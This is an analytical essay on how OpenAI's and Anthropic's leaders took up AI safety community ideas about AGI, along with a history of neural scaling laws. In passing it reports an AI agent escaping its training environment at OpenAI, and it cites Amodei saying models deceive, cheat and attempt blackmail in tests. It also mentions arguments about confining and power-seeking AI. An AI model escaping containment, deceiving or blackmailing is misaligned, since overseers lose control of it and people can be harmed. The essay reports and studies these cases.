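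- Soares thought that an idea near the end would not work unless early AI systems were already very well aligned, meaning that they did what people intended. Altman deleted the sentence.

Other reviewers may have asked for the same changes, and none of the changes affected OpenAI's strategy. Altman kept his claim that releasing increasingly strong models gives society time to adapt, although Soares suspected it was an excuse to keep doing enjoyable work. Altman also kept the promise to share access to AGI widely, a plan Soares compared to putting a nuclear bomb in every household.

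Altman's draft already included the strongest warning, that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential", and Soares simply praised it. So by 2023 Altman was presenting the AI safety community's main fear as his own and taking its advice on wording, but ignoring its advice on what to do.

Altman (2026) attributes his strategy of gradual release to OpenAI's experience. In *Our principles*, he recalls that the company was nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, because it couldn't predict the effects. He now considers that worry misplaced, but says it led OpenAI to release its models in steps.

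In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published a plan for regulation, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains. They proposed an international inspectorate for AI, like the IAEA for nuclear energy, and wanted it to concentrate on existential risk. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. The six people they thanked all worked for OpenAI or sat on its board. Some of them, including Miles Brundage and Jade Leung, had studied AI governance at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, so by then OpenAI could get the community's ideas from its own staff without asking outsiders.

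The links differ a good deal in strength:

| Claim | Where it appears | Earlier source | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could wipe people out without malice, because most goals need resources | *Machine intelligence*, 2015 | Bostrom | Strong: Altman praised the book and repeated its argument |
| People are the weak point in any plan to confine an AI | *Machine intelligence*, 2015 | Yudkowsky; also Vinge | Strong: Altman named the thought experiments |
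| Brain-scale computing helps to date superhuman AI | *Machine intelligence*, 2015 | Moravec and Kurzweil | Moderate: same method, no citation |
| Human-level AI could do great good or great damage | Launch announcement, 2015 | Good, Vinge, Bostrom and many others | Weak: too common an idea |
| A developer should help a careful rival rather than race it | Charter, 2018 | Bostrom and others on AI races | Fairly strong: an unusual promise, but no named reviewers |
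| AI that speeds up its own development is safer if the change is slow | *Planning for AGI and beyond*, 2023 | Good on self-improvement; safety researchers on its speed | Fairly strong: several of them read the draft |
| Releasing models in steps lets society adapt | *Planning for AGI and beyond*, 2023 | OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 | None: Soares objected |
| An international body should inspect the most advanced AI | *Governance of superintelligence*, 2023 | Nuclear inspection; Altman's 2015 proposals | Moderate: staff from the community helped |

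### National competition and abundance

In 2015 Altman dismissed the worry that regulation would let another country build superhuman AI first, because he thought American companies had such a large head start. But in 2023 he warned in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that an autocratic regime with a "decisive superintelligence lead" could do the world as much harm as a misaligned AI. The phrase recalls Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that whoever has it could dominate the world. In July 2024 Altman wrote a newspaper article urging government and industry to make sure that "democratic AI" prevailed over "authoritarian AI", as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*.

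Bostrom had offered the idea of a decisive lead as a reason for care and cooperation, but it can equally be used as a reason to hurry. This may be an example of the attention hazard he described. But a chief executive seeking support in Washington could easily have thought of citing foreign rivals without Bostrom's work.

In 2025, abundance became the main theme of OpenAI's public statements. That February, in *Three Observations*, Altman argued that an AI model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. If the second step up in intelligence costs ten times as much as the first, the third costs a hundred times as much. But Altman thought the value of each step grows even faster than its cost. He also calculated that the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold every year, far faster than under Moore's law. This is the kind of argument Kurzweil made, with newer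 numbers, and it doesn't concern the goals an AI might have.

That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. "Takeoff" is the safety community's word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. In 2015 he had cited self-improving software as a reason things could get out of control very quickly. Now he described an early form of self-improvement as a way to do ten years of research in a year, or even a month. He still put solving alignment ahead of making superintelligence cheap and widely available, but his example of misaligned AI was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling, and he did not mention extinction.

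OpenAI's forecasts also became more exact. When Altman warned about superhuman AI in 2015, he thought it was probably still decades away. In November 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make small scientific discoveries in 2026 and major ones by 2028, according to Business Today's *‘We’ve crossed a major threshold’* (2025). A prediction with a date is easier to sell to investors than the 2015 warning.

### The statements of 2026

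By the spring of 2026, Altman was writing mostly about power and who would hold it. In an untitled blog post written the night after someone threw a petrol bomb at his house, Altman (2026) blamed the quarrels between AI companies on a "ring of power" effect, meaning the lure of being the one who controls AGI. His remedy was to share the technology so widely that nobody has sole control of it. He had raised this fear of a single owner with Musk in 2015, long before he began talking about abundance.

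Two weeks later Altman published five principles in *Our principles*: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He mainly described the risks of AI helping someone make a pathogen or break into computers, though he still wanted "great work on technical alignment". Euronews (2026) noted that he put less emphasis on AGI than the Charter had and left out its promise to stop competing with a safer project. Instead he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further, which is vaguer than the promise and constrains the company less.

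The caution partly returned in June. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when necessary, though they also promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* contrasts this with OpenAI's aim the previous autumn of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June the company expected only that AI systems working with its own researchers might do a significant fraction of its research by that date.

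On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

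Their yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki had suggested a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It measures how badly a piece of text surprises a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the text, and $p_1$ to $p_N$ are the probabilities the model gave to each word before seeing it. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. Its perplexity would be the same if each word had been one of four it rated equally likely. A better model has a lower perplexity. But perplexity alone doesn't show when a model has become too clever for people to supervise, and Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit or say who would check that companies obeyed.

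OpenAI had already suggested a limit in 2023, a yearly cap on growth, but its reasoning had changed. In 2025 Altman had treated alignment as the problem to solve before giving everyone superintelligence. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's later view that even a "perfectly aligned" AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

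Some safety advocates had already called for firm limits on smarter-than-human AI, so Altman and Brockman may have borrowed from them again. But they also had a recent reason of their own, an accident that could frighten even people who have never read about AI risk. OpenAI said publicly that in September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it.

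### Did OpenAI borrow the language for effect?

A simpler explanation, held by cynics, is that OpenAI always wanted to build AGI for its own reasons, talked about extinction only to win over critics and recruits, and changed its language as it came to need them less.

Brockman had called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the removal of the word "safely" from the mission statement with the company's conversion to a for-profit business. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) dates the deletion to 2024, when OpenAI cut the statement to a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. Soares's name on *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested a closer relationship than he and Altman had. Soares had hoped to start a discussion, but Altman never replied to his arguments.

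Cynics can also point to OpenAI's lobbying. In April 2026 the company published a paper on industrial policy for the age of superintelligence. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised some of the paper's suggestions, such as auditing and incident reporting. But he pointed out that OpenAI executives were backing Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies the AI industry likes.

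The timing fits the cynical view less well. Altman wrote his most frightening post before OpenAI existed, when he had no AI company to recruit for. He may have hoped to impress Musk, to whom he proposed OpenAI a few months later, but he had already discussed the drafts with people who worked on AI risk. When OpenAI launched and needed recruits, its founders toned down the talk of danger. A cynic can reply that this was good recruiting, because most machine-learning researchers in 2015 found talk of extinction embarrassing. That may be right, but if the cynical view can explain both giving warnings and leaving them out, we can't learn much from it about why the founders did either.

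Even if OpenAI had been purely cynical, it would have depended on the safety community in its early years. Talking about extinction could help the company only if there were critics and recruits who worried about it, and many of them had got that worry from the community. The cynical view is most useful for explaining the statements since 2024. Promises of abundance, broad access and victory over authoritarian rivals appeal to people who have never heard of Bostrom, and Altman can argue that superintelligence is near and decisive without mentioning that its goals might be indifferent to human welfare.

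Altman now sometimes treats fear of AI as a danger. In August 2026 he said he worried about people so nervous about AI that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE took this as a swipe at Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whom Altman had thanked twice in 2015 for reading his writing.

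## Anthropic and the "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Dario Amodei was vice-president of research at OpenAI until December 2020, when he left with his sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and several other colleagues. They founded Anthropic in early 2021. No other leading AI company has such close ties to the safety community, so Anthropic is the hardest case for anyone who thinks AI companies would talk about AGI even without that community's influence.

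### Founders, investors and friends

When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, it listed its team's earlier research. Some of this research had made AI more capable, including GPT-3, the language model whose development Amodei led. The list also included research on safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described ways a learning program can go wrong, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. In later work on learning from human preferences, Amodei, Paul Christiano and others trained programs by repeatedly asking people which of two clips of a program's behaviour they preferred.

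The safety research also gave Amodei a reason to build bigger models. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted people to give feedback to a language model strong enough to have "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences".

His personal ties to effective altruism are older than the company. He was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away a tenth of one's income. He shared a house with Karnofsky and Christiano while advising Open Philanthropy on technical questions, and Daniela Amodei later married Karnofsky. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, recommended jobs at Anthropic. In 2025 the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board.

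The first money came largely from the same circles. Jaan Tallinn led the $124 million round in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit, also invested. In April 2022 Anthropic, which then had about 40 staff, announced another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Amodei told the newsletter Big Technology in 2025 that he had seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares.

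Anthropic needed these investors less than DeepMind had needed Thiel. By 2021 Microsoft had put a billion dollars into OpenAI, and Amodei's team had built OpenAI's best-known model. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, joined the first round because he thought Amodei was a brilliant scientist. Amodei's pitch was that Anthropic could build leading models for a tenth of the usual cost, which could appeal to investors who had never worried about extinction. Ordinary investors would probably have funded the company too, though they might have pressed for products sooner. By mid-2025 Anthropic had raised nearly $20 billion, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google, and the first two rounds made up less than 4% of the total.

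Anthropic now plays down its connection to effective altruism, as any company would have had reason to do after FTX collapsed. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought the term was a bit outdated, although her husband had co-founded two of the movement's best-known organisations. She has since made a more plausible comparison, likening the relationship to agreeing with some of a political party's ideology without being a member.

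Dario Amodei objects more to the AI safety community's tone. He gets angry when people call him a "doomer", because his father died in 2006 of an illness that was then fatal in about half of cases, and within four years a new treatment could cure 95% of them.

### What the phrase means

The essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei published in October 2024, is mostly about what could go right. In it he defined "powerful AI" as a model with these properties:

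- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. For example, it can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It can do anything a person can do when working remotely, using text, sound, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, and does it better than the most capable people.
- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and work on it alone, asking for clarification when necessary.
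- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei summarised this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The number of copies is so large because training a model takes vastly more computing power than running one copy, so the chips used for training can run a great many copies at once when it ends. He based the figure of millions on the size that computer clusters were expected to reach by about 2027. Models already worked at the speed he described in 2024, when they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty.

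Amodei dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype and "sci-fi baggage". He thought that people who discuss radical AI futures often sound as if they were writing fantasy for a narrow subculture, which stops others from taking them seriously. But his alternative term, powerful AI, describes something close to superintelligence, because it has to outperform Nobel Prize winners rather than just match people. He also ends the essay with a novel by Iain M. Banks, and admits in a footnote that he was breaking his own rule because he found science fiction hard to avoid.

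### From cures to national security

Fifteen months later, Amodei repeated the definition almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* and used it to frighten people. He asked readers to imagine being national security adviser to a major state when 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. They would think ten times as fast as ordinary people, so they could do as much thinking as 500 million such people working at normal speed.

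The adviser would have to worry that the new country might have hostile goals, that terrorists might hire its people, or that a dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even if the country were peaceful, it could put huge numbers of people out of work. Amodei thought a competent official would probably call it the most serious national security threat in a century, "possibly ever". Fortune (2026) opened its report with that line.

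The word "country", which in 2024 had mainly suggested a large number of helpful scientists, now suggested a foreign power, an idea security officials can understand more easily than misaligned AI. Amodei more or less agrees with the conclusion Karnofsky feared such officials would draw, that their own country should build AI first. He wants democracies to deny China advanced chips for a few years and use part of the resulting lead to make AI safer, while still moving fast enough to "comfortably beat the autocracies". He presents this as the only realistic way to gain any time for safety, since he thinks nobody could persuade authoritarian states to stop. But the same essay would give Chinese officials a good reason to build AI faster.

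### The forecast and what happened

In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive "as early as 2026", though it might take much longer. In February 2025 he expected it in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. The next month, Anthropic told the White House to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that it could be one or two years away, with a very strong chance of arriving within the next few. The earliest date slipped by about a year between the two essays, but a forecast of the earliest possible date is hard to prove wrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the January forecast as a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses would arrive within a year or two, and left out most of his hedging.

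Some of his predictions are easier to check. In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Ten months later, according to Axios, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. He hadn't limited the prediction to Anthropic, and he has since pointed out that writing code is only part of a software engineer's job.

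AI was already starting to meet parts of the definition when Amodei wrote the second essay. Models that had struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years earlier were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. The evaluator METR had recently estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person about four hours with a 50% success rate, whereas the definition calls for tasks that last days or weeks.

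Amodei added that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and that models might be building their successors by themselves within one or two years. He is well placed to judge this, but he also runs a company that sells AI models.

The date Anthropic gave the White House is a few months away, and if it is wrong, it is more likely to be off by a year or two than by decades. This is a good record, but it doesn't show that the forecast came from inside knowledge. In 2011, Shane Legg had already forecast 2028, mostly by following Kurzweil's curves.

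### Where Amodei's ideas came from

The idea of many fast copies of an AI was already common in writing on AI risk. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that an intellect could surpass people by thinking faster, by combining many minds or by thinking better, and Amodei's definition includes all three. Karnofsky, Amodei's former housemate, argued on Cold Takes in 2022 that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The people making this argument probably had some influence on Amodei, since he knew them, though he could also have worked it out himself because he had overseen both the training and the running of large models.

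His fear that whoever controls the AI could gain "decisive or dominant power over the world" also resembles Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage. The people he thanked for comments on the 2026 essay included Allan Dafoe, who had led AI governance research at Bostrom's institute, and Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and run Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation. He also thanked an economist, a biologist, several foreign-policy experts and Jim McClave, who invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds.

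Amodei rejects much of the community's best-known argument, that AI trained to pursue many different goals will learn to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them. He thinks people have mistaken a vague story for proof. The argument assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal, but Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they train on. He worries more generally that a far more capable model with some strange fault could be catastrophic even if it didn't seek power. Models already deceive, cheat and attempt blackmail in tests, for many different reasons.

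The most original part of Amodei's 2024 essay drew on economics and biology. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds when something else is in short supply. For example, an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei asked the same question about intelligence. A very intelligent AI would still have to wait for cells to grow, do without data that nobody has collected, and get permission for clinical trials. He therefore rejected the idea of a singularity that transforms the world in days.

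He still expected biology to speed up enormously, for these reasons:

1. About one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or read them, accounts for more than half of progress in biology.
2. A small number of scientists make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.
3. Many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.
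4. So with many more talented researchers, the rate could rise tenfold or more, and medicine might make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

The second step is the weakest, because famous scientists also get better laboratories and more money. Little of this argument could have come from writing on AI risk. Amodei had studied the retina at Princeton and proteins around tumours at Stanford. He told Big Technology that he concluded at Stanford that understanding biology would take "hundreds, thousands of human researchers". AI seemed to him the only technology that could do their work. The idea of a country of geniuses may come as much from his work at Stanford as from Bostrom. His supervisor there, Parag Mallick, read drafts of the 2024 essay.

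### Advocacy with revenue, or belief from results

Anthropic sells software, but some of what it does looks like the work of an advocacy group. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) gave a second $20 million to Public First Action, a group that educates the public about AI and promotes safeguards, and barred it from spending the money on elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a related group that can spend on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). He said his 2026 essay was an attempt to "jolt people awake". Anthropic also chooses what to talk about the way an advocate would. In 2024 Amodei explained that the company talks mostly about risks because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while its own actions can change the risks.

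His critics suspect self-interested motives. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wants rules that suit itself. Quartz described the 2026 essay as a warning from "a podium built out of venture capital". Fortune also noted the irony that Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly because of its emphasis on commercial products, was then heading for nearly $10 billion in annual revenue.

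The other reading is that Amodei and his colleagues believed in AGI because they had watched their own models improve, and that this belief led them to worry about safety. Clark told Big Technology that Amodei looked at the technology and "assumed it would work", and that anyone who assumes this can't help being concerned about safety.

Big Technology traces Amodei's interest in safety to his time at Google, which he joined after the dinner in Menlo Park in the summer of 2015. But Altman had thanked him earlier that year for comments on his blog post about extinction. At that point, Amodei had been in his first AI job, at the Chinese search company Baidu, for only a few months. So he was discussing the danger with Altman around the time he saw his first impressive results, and it is unclear which affected him more. He had worried about technology in general for much longer. He recalls that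 an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about the dangers of robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology had a "profound impact" on him when it came out in 2000, a few months before Yudkowsky and his colleagues founded the Singularity Institute.

The two readings conflict less if one separates the claim that powerful AI is near from the claim that it is dangerous. Amodei bases the first claim on the steady improvement of models as they grow and on the share of Anthropic's code that AI writes. An official can check much of this without trusting him or a safety institute. Amodei bases the second claim partly on tests of Anthropic's models, but safety researchers designed many such tests to look for behaviour they already feared. A warning from Anthropic and the same warning from a safety institute therefore count for rather less than two independent opinions.

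If the advocates stopped speaking out, Anthropic would lose some allies, but Amodei would still have his convictions, his customers and, since November 2026, his public shareholders. The advocates might suffer more if Anthropic stopped paying for their work. Anthropic might never have existed without the safety community, but Amodei would probably still have gone to Baidu, where he was struck by the "very smooth trends" in how speech recognition improved as models got bigger.

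## Experimental results as a separate reason to believe in AGI

Amodei noticed those trends when he was new to AI. In Lex Fridman's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), he recalled that when he joined Baidu in late 2014, everyone in the field kept saying that AI still lacked the right algorithms. He gave the speech network more layers, more data and longer training, and it kept getting better. At first he thought this might be true only of speech.

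Researchers later turned such impressions into scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to experiments, that predict how well a neural network will perform from its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. The scaling hypothesis is the much stronger claim that increasing these things is enough, or nearly enough, to reach AGI. Anyone who finds it convincing has a reason to believe in AGI that doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's arguments, although people from the safety community may still have run the experiments.

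### Evidence before 2020

In 1993, when training one network on 60,000 examples could take three weeks, researchers at Bell Labs looked for ways to predict a network's final error from smaller runs. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, did this on a much larger scale at Baidu. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, roughly doubling the amount of training data each time. For each amount, they searched for the best model size. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time, spread over many graphics chips.

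In all four areas the error followed the same kind of curve:

$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha \, m^{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error on examples the model has not seen, $m$ is the number of training examples, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\beta$ is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls as $m$ grows. For recognising images, $\beta$ was about −0.31, so doubling the data cut the error by about a fifth. For predicting words, it was about −0.066, so doubling the data cut the error by only 4%. Existing theory had predicted a $\beta$ of −0.5 or −1, at which the error would fall much faster.

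Better designs lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. For example, two quite different kinds of network for predicting words had almost the same exponent. A better design therefore gave a one-time improvement, while more data kept helping. Hestness and colleagues expected every curve to flatten eventually, because some errors are unavoidable, but they had not reached that point in any real application. They presented these results as a guide to improving products and planning computer purchases, and did not connect them with AGI.

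Amodei had left Baidu by then and was drawing a bolder conclusion at OpenAI. He described it in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). In an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", he argued that clever new methods matter very little. He thought he had listed seven things that do: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a goal the model can keep getting better at, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable. He dates the document to 2017 but also places it just after the release of GPT-1, OpenAI's first large language model, which came out in 2018.

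He is also inconsistent about when he became convinced. He told Fridman it happened between 2014 and 2017, but he told the investment firm a16z that GPT-2 convinced him in 2019. He told Patel that in 2019 he still gave the idea only a 50% chance. The 50% figure is the most believable, since people rarely remember having been less sure than they were. GPT-2 impressed him because it could do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, it could continue a list of house sizes and prices with plausible, though not very accurate, prices.

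The best-known statement of the general idea is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning with no stake in either company, argued from the history of AI that general methods which use a lot of computing power always work best in the end. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers first tried to build in what people know about the subject. This helped only for a while, and a simpler method based on search or learning overtook it once computers were fast enough. He attributed this to the falling price of computing, on which Moravec and Kurzweil had based their forecasts.

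Sutton's essay contains no measurements, and he may have picked the cases that suit him. A week later, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that every success so far had also needed a lot of human ingenuity. Sutton concedes something similar, that modern vision networks still build in a few assumptions about images. But these networks are much closer to his ideal than the hand-written rules they replaced.

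### Kaplan's law

In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, reported the most important measurements for the scaling hypothesis. They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If it gave the correct token a probability of $p$, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$. Kaplan and colleagues averaged this loss over a large amount of text. The average loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, the measure that OpenAI now proposes for limiting superintelligence.

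For models with plenty of data and enough training, they found:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary), and $N_c$ is a constant, about 88 trillion. Multiplying $N$ by ten multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.076}$, or about 0.84, so the loss falls by about 16% whatever the model's starting size.

The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for 1.5 billion parameters and 1.93 for 15 billion. Perplexity falls from 10 to about 7, which is equivalent to being uncertain between seven equally likely tokens instead of ten. Equal reductions in loss require larger and larger increases in parameters, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many.

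A tenfold increase in model size reduced the loss by only 16%, but the trend was remarkably steady. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data and computing power. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss. Somebody deciding whether to pay for a much larger model could therefore estimate its loss in advance, which is unusual in research.

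They also worked out where their laws had to fail. If developers put most of any extra computing power into larger models, as advised, the data would grow too slowly to support the predicted improvement. They estimated that this would happen at roughly a trillion parameters, though the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### GPT-3 and the correction of 2022

The first big test came in May 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. According to Big Technology, the project took 50–60% of OpenAI's computing power and cost tens of millions of dollars.

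Earlier language models usually needed thousands of examples and extra training for each new task. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training. On the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, it got 64% right with no examples, 68% with one and 71% with several. The last score matched or beat those of models that had been trained specifically for the test and, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. GPT-3 could also add three-digit numbers and write short news articles that people had trouble telling from real ones. It still did poorly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues concluded only that very large language models "may be an important ingredient" in general language systems.

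Two years later, DeepMind found a mistake in Kaplan's advice for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more data. Developers had been following this advice, which was to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data when the budget grew tenfold. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that the model and the data should grow by the same factor, a little over three.

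The error came from how Kaplan's group scheduled training. Developers normally let a model change a lot in response to its mistakes at first and then less and less, so that it settles by the end. Kaplan's group had planned every run for the same length and used losses from partway through. A model stopped early hasn't settled, so it does worse than one whose training was planned to end at that point. This made shorter training look worse than it was and distorted the estimate of how to use a larger computing budget.

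To test their own rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing power as Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but 1.4 trillion tokens of data instead of 300 billion. It did better on nearly everything, including a broad multiple-choice exam on which it scored 67.5%, over seven points above Gopher. They also proposed a more complete formula:

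$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$D$ is the number of training tokens, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants found by experiment. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little data. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of $E$, because nobody can always guess the next word.

This correction partly strengthened the case for scaling, because Hoffmann and colleagues had used models of up to 16 billion parameters to predict how to build a better one with 70 billion. But it also shows that researchers can draw the wrong practical advice from a curve that fits very well, and follow it for two years. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of their data and found that one of their three estimates did not fit it, although *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*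 (2025) restored some confidence in the main result.

Companies have since moved away from the rule because smaller models are cheaper to run for millions of customers. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of about 1,875 for one of Meta's Llama 3 models. Training a small model on that much data would be wasteful if the only aim were to get the lowest loss for a given training budget.

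### From lower loss to AGI

All these formulas predict how well a model guesses text. Someone who concludes that AGI is coming needs several more steps:

1. The loss will keep falling as companies build larger models.
2. A model can't keep getting better at predicting text unless it learns more about whatever produced the text.
3. People wrote most of the text using the abilities that intellectual work requires, so the model will acquire those abilities.
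4. It will then be able to use them on real work as well as a person can.

Sutskever has illustrated the second step with a detective novel. A model that has to predict the name after "the murderer is" on the last page will do much better if it has followed the clues.

Amodei told Fridman that "nothing but inductive inference" supports the first step, that scaling will probably keep working because it has worked so far. He suggested that language contains a long series of patterns, from common words through grammar to the structure of whole arguments, and that larger networks pick up rarer ones. He called this pure speculation. He also thought companies might run out of good data, or models might stop improving for a reason nobody understands, though he would bet against both.

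The loss is also a poor guide to particular abilities. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard piece of reasoning, and a new model gives the right answer a probability of 90% where the old one gave 10%. The new model is far better at reasoning, but its average loss is only about 0.002 lower, or a tenth of one percent. A much bigger fall could come entirely from better grammar and more knowledge of football. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth progress in the loss could hide sudden changes in ability, much as you can't tell from figures for economic growth which technologies caused it.

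People who accepted the measurements could still expect AGI to be a long way off. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Some readers calculated that at that rate a single run would cost a trillion dollars by about 2025. They concluded that unless AGI arrived first, the money would run out and AI would go through another slump. Computing power grew more slowly than that, and in late 2024 Amodei estimated that a leading model cost around a billion dollars.

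The case for AGI also depends less on predicting text than it did in 2020. Companies now train their models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for solving problems in mathematics or programming. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees the same steady improvement from this training. But Patel pointed out that no one has published a scaling law for it, so outsiders have to rely more on tests of the finished models.

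### Who did the work

Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he and the colleagues who later founded Anthropic were among the first to recognise scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. That is fair for large language models, but several of the main results came from elsewhere:

| Result | Date | Where | Link to the safety community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error falls predictably with more data in four areas | 2017 | Baidu | Little: Amodei had worked there earlier |
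| The transformer, the design behind today's language models | 2017 | Google | None apparent |
| One formula for error from model size and data together | September 2019 | Universities | None apparent |
| Loss predicted from size, data and computing power | January 2020 | OpenAI | Strong |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | Strong |
| Correct balance between model size and data | 2022 | DeepMind | Weak |

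The university result is *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, which came out four months before Kaplan's paper. Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review* traces the modern study of scaling laws to Hestness and then Rosenfeld, so the basic finding hardly depended on OpenAI. Kaplan and colleagues did cover a wider range of sizes and add the link to computing power.

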